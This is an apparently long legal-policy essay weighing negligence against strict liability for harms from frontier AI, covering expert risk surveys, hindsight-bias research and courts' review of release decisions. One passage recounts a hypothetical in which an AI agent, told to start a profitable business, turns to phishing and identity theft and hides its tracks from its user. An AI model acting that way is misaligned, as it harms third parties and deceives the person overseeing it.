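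However, he was discussing the size of damages awards, where errors in both directions can cancel out. A finding of negligence is yes or no, so errors need not cancel. Suppose the true chance of harm is 0.5%, so the developer was right to skip the delay. Suppose also that nine juries in ten would estimate the chance at 0.1%, and the tenth at 4.1%. Their estimates are correct on average, but one jury in ten would still make a careful developer pay for a $10 billion harm. It is also doubtful that jurors who know the disaster happened would be free of systematic error.

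### How far experts disagree about severe harm

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the analysis covered 1,580 researchers. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 18.3%, and about a quarter of respondents put the chance at 25% or more. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported a median of 5% in the 2023 survey.

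Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the latest survey responded, and people at frontier companies were probably underrepresented. The results still show that neither a high nor a low estimate is a fringe view.

Juries might hear more extreme disagreement than this, because each side looks for a witness whose estimate helps its case. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a project that deliberately brought together 22 people who disagreed. The concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly generalist forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%, lower by a factor of more than 160.

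Plaintiffs may even find high estimates of the risk among employees of the company they are suing. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade at more than 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Courts can often admit employees' statements about matters within their job as evidence against their employer. But Hubinger was talking about AI in general, and someone could share his view and still consistently think that a particular release adds almost nothing to the danger.

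Weil makes a related point to Filan. A court would ask what the people who trained and deployed a particular system should have thought its risk was, not how likely AI is overall to cause human extinction. Surveys about extinction therefore have little relevance to a jury's decision, though surveys about smaller disasters have somewhat more.

Experts seem less divided about smaller disasters. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with excellent forecasting records, how likely AI was to cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050 (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster said 70%. They most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.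 The percentages are medians, so individuals within each group may still disagree widely.

In the same survey, the estimated risk depended heavily on the assumed pace of AI progress. The median expert gave a 0.08% chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if progress is slow, and a 1% chance if it is rapid. Two experts who disagree only about the pace of progress could therefore give estimates that differ by a factor of about twelve, which might be enough to put them on opposite sides of the threshold in the invented case.

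In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Over three rounds, participants read one another's anonymous arguments and could revise their answers. They still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI, than about some with a track record, such as cybercrime. Expert witnesses at a trial also exchange arguments, but opposing sides pay them, so they are unlikely to agree more than these participants did.

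### How far experts agree about precautions

Experts seem to agree more about what developers should do than about the risks. *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, received 51 responses from people at AI companies, universities and civil society organizations. Ninety-eight percent agreed that leading developers should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, commission outside audits, restrict unsafe uses and have people try to make their models misbehave (red teaming). The sample was small and the field has changed a lot since, but no later survey appears to have covered safety practices in the same detail.

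More recent evidence is less specific. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to imagine that companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The average estimated probability of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities within five years fell from 21.5% to 12%, and expected severity fell for all 24 risks. The experts also rated developers of general-purpose models as highly responsible for nearly all the risks. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the efforts or ask which ones would work, so a jury could not use the results to decide whether a particular safeguard was worth its cost.

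The latest AI Impacts survey suggests that agreement weakens when a precaution means going slower. In the survey, 72% of respondents wanted more AI safety research. Portfolio reports that when asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster than now, 34% chose slower and 29% chose the current pace. The precaution in the invented case is a delay, and the researchers were almost evenly divided among the three paces.

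People who endorse the same practice may also mean different things by it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) advocates rigorous outside evaluation of developers against relevant standards, but as shown earlier, the existing standards leave the hardest choices open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI's framework 0% for open-ended red teaming by outsiders because the framework had no process for outsiders to find dangers the company had not already listed. The framework did provide for independent testing of listed capabilities when "available and feasible," so OpenAI and its critics could both truthfully say they support outside testing.

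This level of agreement is enough for some cases. A developer that released a frontier model without testing it for dangerous capabilities would have trouble finding a credible expert to defend the decision. The agreement helps much less when the developer ran the usual tests and the plaintiff argues that the developer should have spent another $50 million.

### Ranking precautions without knowing the risk

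A defender of negligence could reply that juries can compare precautions without knowing the absolute risk. Suppose the developer in the invented case could also have installed a $5 million filter that blocks dangerous requests and cuts the risk by 40%. The filter would remove 8% of the risk per million dollars, while the delay would remove 1%. The filter reduces risk more per dollar whether the initial chance of harm is 0.01% or 5%, so a jury could rank the two precautions without deciding which expert is right.

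But the ranking does not show whether either precaution was worth taking. The filter prevents at least $5 million of expected harm only if the initial chance of harm is 0.125% or higher. On the 0.01% estimate, it prevents $400,000, and the developer could reasonably skip the filter as well as the delay. The jury still needs at least a rough estimate of the absolute risk to find a breach.

Sometimes the developer's own conduct implies an estimate of the chance of harm. If it paid $50 million for the delay to halve the risk, it acted as though that chance was at least 1%. It would then struggle to argue that the risk was too small to justify a $5 million filter, since adding the filter to the delay would have been worthwhile at any initial chance above 0.25%. The developer might answer that it delayed the release for commercial reasons. Still, this is ordinary evidence that juries can assess,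 and a rival's spending on safety could be used in a similar way.

Precautions are also harder to rank when they address different dangers. The filter might stop criminals from using the model for a cyberattack but do nothing about a model that misbehaves on its own. To compare it with a safeguard against misbehaviour, a jury would have to know which danger was more likely, and experts disagree about that too. When Saeri and colleagues asked their panel to choose the three kinds of risk that concerned them most, no more than 27% of the experts chose any one kind.

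So the reply works for cheap precautions and for developers whose safety spending makes no sense on any view of the risk. Comparison helps little with the hard cases, which involve expensive precautions against rare disasters.

### Whether the technology is too complex for courts

A different objection to negligence is that courts would struggle with the engineering questions. Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin raised this objection about self-driving cars in *Automated Vehicles and Manufacturer Responsibility for Accidents* (2019). They predicted that disputes about blame would give way to the "examination of esoteric, alleged engineering failures," which would be "needlessly contentious and costly."

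Ramakrishnan, who quotes them, thinks this worry is probably overblown. In lawsuits over dangerous car designs, courts look at the carmaker's policies, its deliberate decisions about releasing the car and the fatality rate of the model line. In lawsuits over careless hiring or supervision, they look at accident rates and staff training, and don't need a neuroscientist to explain why the employee made a mistake. A court could similarly ask what tests an AI developer ran, what the results were and why it released the model anyway. In the Raine case, jurors could decide whether a week of safety evaluation was enough without understanding how the model produced its replies.

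This is a good answer to the complexity objection, but it does not resolve disagreement about risk. A car's fatality rate is based on a huge number of journeys. Developers can collect similar figures for frequent failures, such as dangerous medical advice, but not for disasters that have never happened. A court could read every document behind the decision to skip the $50 million delay and still not know whether 0.01% or 5% was the better estimate. The documents would help most if they included an estimate by the developer's own staff, although a company that expects to be sued has a reason not to write one down.

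Ramakrishnan concedes that a related concern about causation has somewhat more force. A plaintiff must show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the harm, and it is hard to trace the effect of a missing test through an opaque model. In the invented case, if the delay would have halved the risk, there is only an even chance that it would have prevented the disaster. The usual standard of proof is "more likely than not," so a plaintiff could prove that skipping the delay was negligent and still lose.

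Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a patient took twice the maximum dose of a drug because of a hospital's error and developed a fatal lung disease. Judge Guido Calabresi held that when an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that this version of the rule may be unusually generous to plaintiffs, but he finds similar leniency throughout negligence law, particularly where the evidence of carelessness is strong.

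### The exchange between Frazier and Weil

In June 2025, Frazier and Weil debated what to do if courts and governments do not know enough about AI. In AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), Frazier grants that tort law has adapted well to new technologies, but he worries that judges without deep technical knowledge could steer AI development in unintended ways, and that states lack the specialists to enforce their own laws. He thinks terms such as "unreasonable risk" would leave companies unsure what the law requires, and that this would hurt small companies most because they cannot afford large compliance teams. He concludes that relying heavily on tort liability may be premature, and that Congress should prevent the states from creating fifty different regimes.

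This is not an argument for strict liability. Frazier also criticizes the Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, which could make developers pay even if they had been very careful.

Weil agrees that governments have limited expertise but thinks this makes liability more attractive. Regulators have to decide before anyone gets hurt how much safety to require, and they cannot do that well without some agreement about the size of the risk. Under liability, courts can wait until an injury occurs and then make the developer pay. The developer, which knows the most about its own systems, decides which precautions to take.

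Weil often writes about liability in general, but this argument works much better for strict liability than for negligence. In a negligence suit over the skipped delay, the court would have to decide whether the chance of harm was above 1%. Under strict liability, it would decide whether the model caused the harm and how large the loss was. Expert disagreement about risk is therefore a reason to prefer strict liability when the developer can pay for the damage.

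Under strict liability, though, the developer still has to estimate the risk before the release. If it believes the chance of harm is 0.01%, it expects the delay to save it only $0.5 million in damages, so it will release the model on schedule. Developers may be better informed than juries, but Weil himself tells Filan that even the leading labs do not know how to build safe systems. Developers may also be unusually optimistic, since people who think a model is very dangerous are less likely to release it. Strict liability makes an overconfident developer pay damages, but only after the harm has happened.

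A more immediate problem with Frazier's conclusion is that courts cannot wait for the science to settle. He discusses the suit Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son killed himself. A federal judge had allowed the suit to proceed, and a court has to decide a case like that under some rule. Frazier accepts that without federal rules, such decisions will probably determine how the law handles AI harms. The ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that he supported would not have supplied a federal standard of care, and the Senate removed it from the budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

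Weil's position is weakest for the disasters that experts disagree about most. No developer could pay for a million deaths, so he wants courts to award punitive damages in smaller cases that could have gone much worse, based on the probability of the larger disaster. In the example he gives Filan, a system had a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of wiping out humanity. With about eight billion people alive, the second risk alone amounts to some 8,000 expected deaths. If another expert testified that the chance of extinction was 1 in 100 million, the figure would be 80, and the jury would have to choose between the two estimates.

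## Hindsight bias in judging precautions

Jurors who have to choose between two estimates of a risk already know that the harm happened. Negligence law requires them to ignore that knowledge and judge the developer by what it should have known beforehand. People do this badly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event more foreseeable once one knows that it happened. A precaution that seemed unnecessary before an accident can therefore seem obviously necessary afterwards.

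The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first described the bias in 1975. In one of his experiments, people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated how likely each of several endings had been. Those told that a particular ending had occurred rated it more likely than those told no ending, even when asked to answer as if they did not know it. Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021) successfully repeated this work in *Retrospective and Prospective Hindsight Bias*. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect between small and medium by the usual standards in psychology. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, single out negligence, product liability and medical malpractice as areas of law where the bias matters.

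### How the bias tips the Hand formula

In the earlier example, delaying a release costs $50 million and halves the chance of a $10 billion harm, so skipping the delay is a breach only if that chance is above 1%. Suppose a well-informed observer would have put the chance at 0.8% before the release. The delay would then have prevented $40 million of expected harm, so skipping it was not a breach. Jurors who know about the disaster might estimate that the chance before the release was 1.2%. With the same delay cost and the same potential loss, the delay would then have prevented $60 million of expected harm, and skipping it was a breach.

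The same error would not change the verdict in a clearer case. If the observer's estimate had been 0.01%, jurors would have to inflate it a hundredfold to reach a different verdict. How much the bias matters to developers therefore depends on how many of their decisions fall near the line between reasonable care and negligence, and on how much hindsight inflates jurors' estimates.

### Experiments on precautions

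Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, based an experiment on the Hand formula. Their 76 participants, all Stanford undergraduates, listened to a half-hour recording with slides about a city that had built a drawbridge. For $100,000 a year, the city could employ an operator through the winter to raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would do about $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%.

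One group acted as planners, hearing the evidence at a planning hearing and deciding whether the city should hire the operator. The rest acted as jurors and heard nearly the same testimony at a trial, after the city had decided against an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery. They were told to find the city liable if the chance of a flood, on the information available at the time, had been above 10%. While 24% of the planners voted to hire the operator, 57% of the jurors found the city liable for not hiring one.

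The estimates differed less than the verdicts. The planners put the yearly chance of a flood at about 9% and the jurors at about 13%, based on combining the averages that Kamin and Rachlinski give for each group. Those figures fall on either side of the 10% line, which helps explain why findings against the city more than doubled. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that some participants may have chosen a verdict first and then a probability to match. The experiment also left out the plaintiff's burden of proof, and its jurors did not deliberate.

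Reid Hastie, David Schkade and John Payne made a similar comparison in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (1999), using members of the public instead of students. The case concerned a railway that kept running trains on track that safety officials considered dangerous. People who knew that a train had derailed were much more likely to condemn the railway than people who judged the danger beforehand.

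Susan and Gary LaBine (1996) studied how people judge therapists with potentially violent patients. As Peters (1999) recounts in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, some participants learned that the patient became violent, some that he harmed nobody, and some nothing about the outcome. Those who knew of violence rated it as more foreseeable than the other two groups did and were more likely to conclude that the therapist had not taken reasonable precautions. The LaBines suspected the same error in *Davis v. Lhim*, a Michigan case in which a psychiatrist's patient shot his mother. The court held that she was a foreseeable victim, although the only sign of a threat to her was a two-year-old note that her son kept "threatening his mother for money."

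Better risk estimates would not fully solve the problem, because a bad outcome makes a decision look worse even when everyone agrees on the odds. Peters describes an experiment in which Jonathan Baron and John Hershey told participants that 8% of patients die from a certain heart operation. Participants still rated a surgeon's decision to operate as worse if the patient had died. This effect, which psychologists call outcome bias, seems to grow with the severity of the injury, although the findings are mixed. In another study that Peters discusses, anaesthesiologists reviewed 21 cases, and their ratings of the care as appropriate fell by 31% when they believed the injury was permanent instead of temporary. If jurors react the same way, outcome bias would harm developers most in cases of severe injury, which are the cases that most worry people about frontier AI.

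Judges also show hindsight bias. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment, including hindsight bias, and found all five. But as Guthrie (2007) explains in *Misjudging*, the hindsight question concerned the likely outcome of an appeal in a prisoner's lawsuit, so it did not test how judges evaluate precautions. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment that asked judges about negligence, in a criminal case, and found the bias there too. It describes the earlier evidence on professional judges as "sparse and inconsistent," and in 1998 Hastie and the economist Kip Viscusi found judges less susceptible than jurors. Moving AI cases from juries to judges might therefore reduce the bias a little, but would not eliminate it.

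### When the outcome is real evidence

Some of the change in people's risk estimates after an accident is rational, because the accident is evidence of how dangerous the activity was. The less people knew beforehand, the more they can learn from it.

Suppose a juror hears one expert put the chance of disaster at 0.01% and another at 5%. From their testimony alone, she thinks there is a 90% chance that the first is right. Her average estimate is then about 0.5%, below the 1% at which the delay becomes worthwhile. But a disaster is 500 times more likely if the second expert is right. Once she takes into account that the disaster happened, the probability that the second expert is right rises from 10% to about 98%, and her average estimate rises to 4.9%. That is above the 1% threshold, even though she has made no mistake in her reasoning about the model.

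Her new estimate is the wrong one for deciding negligence, since the developer could not have known about the disaster when it released the model. But the disaster may also be evidence of what the developer did know. A model with a 5% chance of causing a disaster would probably have shown more warning signs in testing than one with a 0.01% chance. Sanchirico (2003) argues in *Finding Error* that legal scholars have failed to separate hindsight bias from this rational use of an outcome to judge what other people believed. Wittlin's *Hindsight Evidence* similarly criticizes courts for deciding "in a scattershot fashion" how to handle information about outcomes.

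For most technologies, the distinction between hindsight bias and legitimate learning from an accident has little practical effect. One more brake failure hardly changes anyone's estimate of how often brakes fail, so a large shift after an accident must be mostly bias. With frontier AI, the legitimate shift could be very large because experts' initial estimates of the risk differ so widely. Telling jurors to ignore the outcome would therefore exclude the best evidence on the question that divides the experts. But a judge who let jurors consider it would have to explain that the outcome may show how dangerous the model was without showing that the developer could have known. Most jurors would probably struggle to keep those two issues separate.

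Foresight is not necessarily more accurate than hindsight. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet materialized, in which case hindsight partly corrects a mistake. Even then, a developer would lose the case despite having judged the risk as any reasonable person would have.

### Warnings, split trials and later improvements

Courts have tried several ways to limit hindsight bias. Judges commonly instruct juries that a bad outcome does not prove negligence. Peters collects the research on whether such measures work. The main results appear below, along with the instruction that Kamin and Rachlinski tested.

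| Measure | Setting | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge warns about hindsight and asks jurors to imagine other outcomes | Flood experiment | 56% found the city liable, against 58% without the warning |
| Defence lawyer warns against second-guessing in the closing argument | Mock trial | Findings of negligence fell from 57% to 37%, against 29% among people who did not know the outcome |
| Jurors estimate the chances of other outcomes and suggest one of their own | Arizona jury pool, judging an audit | About two-thirds of the bias disappeared |
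| Jury decides liability before hearing about damages | Real trials, reported in 1963 | Defence verdicts rose from 34% to 56% |
| Jury decides liability before hearing about damages | Simulated trial | Plaintiffs won 62.5% of the time, down from 87.5%, but received larger awards |

Asking people to resist the bias had very little effect in most of these studies. The closing argument is an exception, and Peters thinks it succeeded partly by appealing to jurors' sense of fairness. The exercises that worked best made people write down or explain how events could have gone differently. Jeffrey Rachlinski, the law professor who ran the flood experiment with Kamin, thought such exercises were too intrusive for a courtroom. Peters is more hopeful because jurors already do something similar when they argue with one another. The few studies he found of groups of three to five people showed that discussion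 reduced the bias slightly.

A split trial hides the extent of the injuries until the jury has decided whether the defendant was negligent. That may work well for a car crash, but it would do little after a nationally reported failure of hospital computers, since the jurors would have followed the story in the news. Christine Jolls, Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler proposed a more radical version in which jurors don't learn what the defendant did until they have decided what it should have done. They concede that this is possible only if either choice could have caused the injury. A developer deciding whether to delay a release usually doesn't face such a choice, but one deciding whether its model should discuss software vulnerabilities might, because openness helps attackers and refusal may leave defenders exposed.

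The bar on using later safety improvements to prove fault exists mainly to avoid discouraging improvements, but it also keeps evidence that could encourage hindsight bias from the jury. Rachlinski thought it one of the more promising measures. It works only if jurors never hear about the improvement, as Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos illustrated by giving judges and jurors a case about a man burned while pouring petrol from a can. Guthrie reports that none of the judges who read only the basic facts found the manufacturer liable, but 25% did among those who also read about a later recall letter and were told that a court had excluded it. Findings of liability rose similarly among jurors, from about 9% to 27%. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, by Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, likewise found that judges struggled to disregard evidence they were not supposed to use.

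Frontier developers will have trouble keeping their later improvements from jurors. They often announce new safeguards after an incident, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion, and they release new models every few months. By the time a case reaches trial, the defendant may have sold several safer versions of the model. The student note *Hindsight Bias and the Subsequent Remedial Measures Rule* argues that courts should fix the exception for disputes about feasibility, which lets in more of this evidence. A developer can usually avoid that exception by conceding that the safeguard was possible, but it then has to rest its defence on cost or on how small the risk seemed.

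### Standards fixed before the accident

Rachlinski made a more general argument in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight*, first published in 1998. He doubted that any courtroom procedure could eliminate the bias, so he looked for rules that don't require jurors to estimate how likely the accident seemed beforehand. If a standard existed before the accident, jurors can ask whether the defendant met it. His main example is custom. Mississippi's highest court gave this reason in 1985 for judging doctors by the profession's practices. Rachlinski acknowledged that an industry's customs can be too lax, but he thought courts were missing an opportunity by relying on them so little outside medicine.

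The bias should therefore be worst where no such standard exists. A frontier developer accused of doing too little testing or releasing a model too soon is in this position, because the available standards mostly leave those decisions to the developer. The jury must then decide for itself what a reasonable developer would have done, while already knowing what happened. The lack of settled standards thus makes hindsight bias worse, so the two are not independent reasons to distrust negligence here.

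The same reasoning supports writing specific standards in advance at least as much as it supports strict liability. Even a developer's own safety framework helps a little, because it was written before the accident. A jury doesn't have to estimate any probabilities to check whether the company ran the tests it promised. But a jury that thinks the accident was obvious in retrospect can still decide that those promises were inadequate.

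### Written risk assessments

A developer might hope to protect itself by recording its estimate of the risk and its reasons for rejecting a precaution. The record would show what the company believed at the time and that it did the weighing the Hand formula requires.

Experiments by Viscusi suggest that analysing a risk carefully can backfire on a company. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he gave people eligible for jury service cases about a carmaker that had decided against a safety improvement. They tended to punish the company more if it had analysed the risk carefully, and to award larger punitive damages if it had placed a higher value on human life in its calculations. The second result is perverse, because a company that values life more highly will install more safety equipment. Part of the explanation may be anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on the first number one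 sees. In a study Guthrie describes, mock jurors awarded about $90,000 when the plaintiff's lawyer asked for $100,000, and nearly $300,000 in the same case when the lawyer asked for $500,000.

A developer's memo might put the chance of a $10 billion cyberattack at 0.4% and conclude that a $50 million delay is not worthwhile. That conclusion is correct under the Hand formula, since the expected loss is $40 million. After an attack, the plaintiff's lawyer would present the memo as proof that the company knew of the danger and decided to save money. If the company had never estimated the risk, it could have said that nobody foresaw the attack.

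SB 53 requires large developers to produce some such documents, but they have some choice about how specific to be. Viscusi's results give them a reason to write about processes and capabilities instead of probabilities and dollars. Courts would then lack the evidence they most need to judge whether a precaution was worth its cost.

Viscusi's cases involved a known defect and a deliberate decision not to fix it. Jurors may be more forgiving of a company that tried to estimate an uncertain danger and published the result before anyone was hurt. Strict liability would reduce the problem, because a plaintiff could win compensation without using the developer's internal estimates. Those estimates would become central evidence again if courts also awarded the punitive damages that Weil proposes.

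### Verdicts in real trials

Malpractice defendants win most of their trials, which they would not do if hindsight bias dominated. Peters cites a study in which doctors won 58% of the jury verdicts in cases that their own insurer's consultants had classed as "indefensible." In another, anaesthesiologists reviewed 12 scenarios based on real trials and disagreed significantly with the jury in five. In four of those five, the jury had cleared a doctor whom the reviewers faulted. Ten years later, in *Twenty Years of Evidence on the Outcomes of Malpractice Claims* (2009), Peters reported that doctors won 80% to 90% of jury trials when the evidence of negligence was weak, about 70% when it was evenly balanced and half when it was strong.

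Peters offers several explanations. Many jurors distrust people who sue. In a study of Delaware jurors who had heard claims against businesses, four out of five agreed that people are too quick to sue, and only a third thought that most plaintiffs have legitimate grievances. Jurors may also blame a badly injured victim to reassure themselves that the same thing could not happen to them. Jurors in real trials also hear more facts than participants in a short experiment, including the defendant's side of the story, and they take their verdicts more seriously.

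This is good evidence against the strongest claims about hindsight, but it is limited because a verdict reflects every influence on the jury at once. Nobody can observe how the same jurors would have judged the doctor before the patient was hurt, so a bias in favour of doctors could hide a large hindsight bias. Most claims also settle, and those that reach trial are not typical.

Malpractice is also a poor model for AI because doctors have traditionally been judged by professional custom. This is the kind of protection that Rachlinski recommends, although Peters notes that courts have been moving away from it. Doctors' success in court is therefore consistent with Rachlinski's theory and may not carry over to defendants without such a standard. Jurors also tend to sympathize with doctors. The Delaware jurors were generally favourable to business, but a large AI company whose model has just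 caused a disaster may not receive the same goodwill.

Peters adds that most people injured by negligence never sue. In a California study, only one in ten negligently injured patients filed a claim. If doctors escape liability for most of their careless mistakes, some excess liability in the remaining cases may bring their incentives closer to the right level. The same could be true of small, scattered AI harms, such as fraud whose victims never learn that a model was involved. It is unlikely to apply to a disaster, because the victims would know about it and lawyers would compete to represent them.

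### From floods to frontier AI

None of the experiments described here involved AI, and the biggest difficulty in applying them to frontier AI is that those cases would involve much smaller probabilities. In the flood experiment, hindsight raised the average estimate from about 9% to 13%, an increase of roughly 40%, or four percentage points. Both figures describe the same change for the flood, but they imply very different estimates for a rare disaster. If hindsight raised a 0.1% estimate by 40%, the result would be 0.14%, whereas adding four percentage points would make it 4.1%.

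In the earlier example of the $50 million delay, the threshold was 1%. If hindsight multiplies estimates by 1.4, it changes the verdict only when the chance had seemed between about 0.7% and 1%. If it adds four percentage points, it changes the verdict in every case below the threshold, because even a chance of 0.01% becomes more than 4%. Peters quotes Rachlinski's estimate that the bias gives perceived probability a 15% boost, which could also mean either a proportional increase or added percentage points. An experiment with a one-in-a-thousand hazard would be far more useful for this debate than another with a one-in-ten hazard.

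Other differences might strengthen or weaken the effect. Psychologists think that people who know an outcome rearrange the earlier facts into a story that leads to it. A plaintiff suing over an AI disaster would have plenty of material for such a story, since prominent researchers have predicted disasters for years and surveys record their estimates. But a strange failure inside a model may be harder to explain than a flood, and jurors may find it harder to believe that anyone should have foreseen it.

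### Why the bias supports strict liability only in part

In the first hypothetical case, a developer has spent $1 million on testing, which leaves a 1% chance of a $200 million loss. A second precaution would cost $1.5 million and halve that chance, preventing $1 million of expected harm. Reasonable care does not require the second precaution, but jurors looking back at a disaster would think that it did. The developer would spend $2.5 million in total if it took the precaution and owe no damages, compared with an expected total of $3 million, including $2 million in damages, if it did not. It will therefore take the precaution, wasting the $500,000 by which the cost exceeds the expected harm prevented.

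If the second precaution cost $3 million and jurors still demanded it, the developer would skip it and accept liability for any disaster. It would then take the same precautions and bear the same losses as under strict liability. Drawing on Rachlinski, Peters makes the general point that moderate bias leads defendants to spend too much on safety, while extreme bias leads them back to the right precautions because they expect to pay anyway.

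Hindsight bias gives some support to the case for strict liability. If jurors find a breach after almost every disaster, litigating reasonable care is expensive and rarely changes the result. If they find one only some of the time, developers face that expense and can't predict the result. Strict liability removes the expense and uncertainty of deciding breach, but hindsight could still influence a judge who decides after a disaster whether building the model was abnormally dangerous.

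Hindsight bias supports strict liability less than it first seems to, because it leads courts to hold careful developers liable rather than to excuse careless ones. Strict liability would not remove this unfairness to defendants, since it would make every careful developer pay for the harm its systems cause. The case for strict liability therefore has to rest on better incentives and more predictable results, or on the separate view that developers should bear the residual risk anyway.

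Scholars who accept the evidence have also drawn different conclusions from it. Russell Korobkin and Thomas Ulen recommended wider use of strict liability or more safety regulation in advance. Jolls, Sunstein and Thaler suggested requiring clear and convincing proof of negligence. Hal Arkes and Cindy Schipani considered judging doctors only by their good faith, as courts often judge company directors, before settling on split trials. Rachlinski's preference for custom would also help defendants. Peters wanted courts to test more even-handed reforms before adopting any of these.

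Hindsight bias also casts doubt on Weil's prediction that a company running the usual tests will probably escape liability. If the bias is as strong as it was in the flood experiment, many jurors would find those tests inadequate. Weil may still be right about ordinary injuries, where jurors can compare the company with its competitors, but a developer would be unwise to rely on his prediction after a catastrophe for which there is no settled standard.

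## Whether negligence reaches the decision to build or release a model

Suppose a developer runs every known safety test and then releases its model, which does serious harm in a way that none of the tests could have revealed. The victim can't name a safeguard that the developer left out, so she can only argue that it should never have released the model. Weil expects this argument to fail in a negligence case, but Ramakrishnan expects it to reach a jury and often succeed. If Weil is right, victims of some serious AI harms would get nothing even if courts were very good at deciding what careful testing requires.

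### The narrow inquiry

Weil bases his prediction on road accidents, where courts ask whether the driver was speeding but not whether making the trip or driving an SUV was worth the risk. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Liability for AI Harms*, he says that courts in AI cases will probably ask whether some "off the shelf technique or practice" would have prevented the injury and whether a reasonable person would have used it. A plaintiff would lose if no such technique existed or if it would not have prevented her injury.

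Weil gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that phishing and identity theft are the easiest way to do this, and it covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not notice. The victims would have to prove that the developer failed to adopt a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and there may not have been one. Weil thinks that a developer that ran the usual tests would probably escape liability for misuse even if its engineers had known that its guardrails were unlikely to work. He also thinks products liability would not help much, because the plaintiff would usually have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury.

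*Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, says that some failures come from "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent." It argues that negligence has "no purchase" on these failures because a court could not name any reasonable precaution that the developer should have taken.

Weil told The Cognitive Revolution that this narrowness is "not part of the black letter doctrine." He is describing what courts do in practice, so citing a broader rule does not refute him unless courts apply it. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a post summarizing his first article on the subject, says that other scholars contest his account of existing law only "on the margin," but Ramakrishnan's objection is more fundamental.

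### Care and activity level

Economists who study accidents distinguish how carefully people do something from their activity level, which is whether and how much they do it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The detour puts more pedestrians at risk, but Ramakrishnan accepts that few judges, if any, would let a jury hold the driver liable for choosing it.

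One explanation, which he attributes to the economist Steven Shavell, is that courts are not competent to decide how much of an activity is too much. A court would have to know what the detour was worth to the driver, which nobody has a record of, whereas it could much more easily find out whether the driver was speeding.

The distinction between care and activity level fits only one of Weil's road examples. Whether to make the trip is a question of activity level, but choosing an SUV over a lighter car is about how to travel, which looks more like a question of care. Courts ignore both choices, so something other than the economists' distinction must keep the choice of vehicle out of court, such as the fact that most people regard large cars as normal.

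Ramakrishnan replies that many risky decisions can be described either as too much of an activity or as carelessness in carrying it out, and cites Stephen Gilles's 1992 article *Rule-Based Negligence and the Regulation of Activity Levels*. Releasing a model despite a substantial residual risk could count as releasing too much, or as carelessness in the business of developing and releasing models. Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural.

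Delays blur the line between taking precautions and deciding whether to release a model. Weil told Filan that if a developer is not confident that a system is safe, he wants the developer to wait, perhaps for six months, until better tools for understanding models exist. Waiting is a precaution that burdens the developer, much like a longer round of testing, but it is also a decision not to release the model during that time. If a court can fault a developer for spending one week on safety tests instead of several months, it is hard to see why it could not in principle fault one for releasing a model in March instead of September. The same reasoning seems to extend to the decision to release a model at all, because never releasing it is an indefinite delay.

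Ramakrishnan is right about the concepts, but this does not show what courts will do. A judge who thinks courts should not review the release of a new technology can rule that way whether the lawyers call the release a matter of care or of activity.

### *Bolton v. Stone* and *Lance v. Wyeth*

Ramakrishnan therefore cites cases in which courts were willing to question a whole activity. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), a batsman hit a cricket ball out of the ground and it struck a woman in the road. In the House of Lords, Lord Reid wrote that if a club cannot play on a ground without creating a substantial risk, then cricket "should not be played there at all." He also refused to consider how difficult it would have been to keep the balls in. On his reasoning, the lack of a workable precaution would not have excused the club, which is close to the opposite of what Weil predicts.

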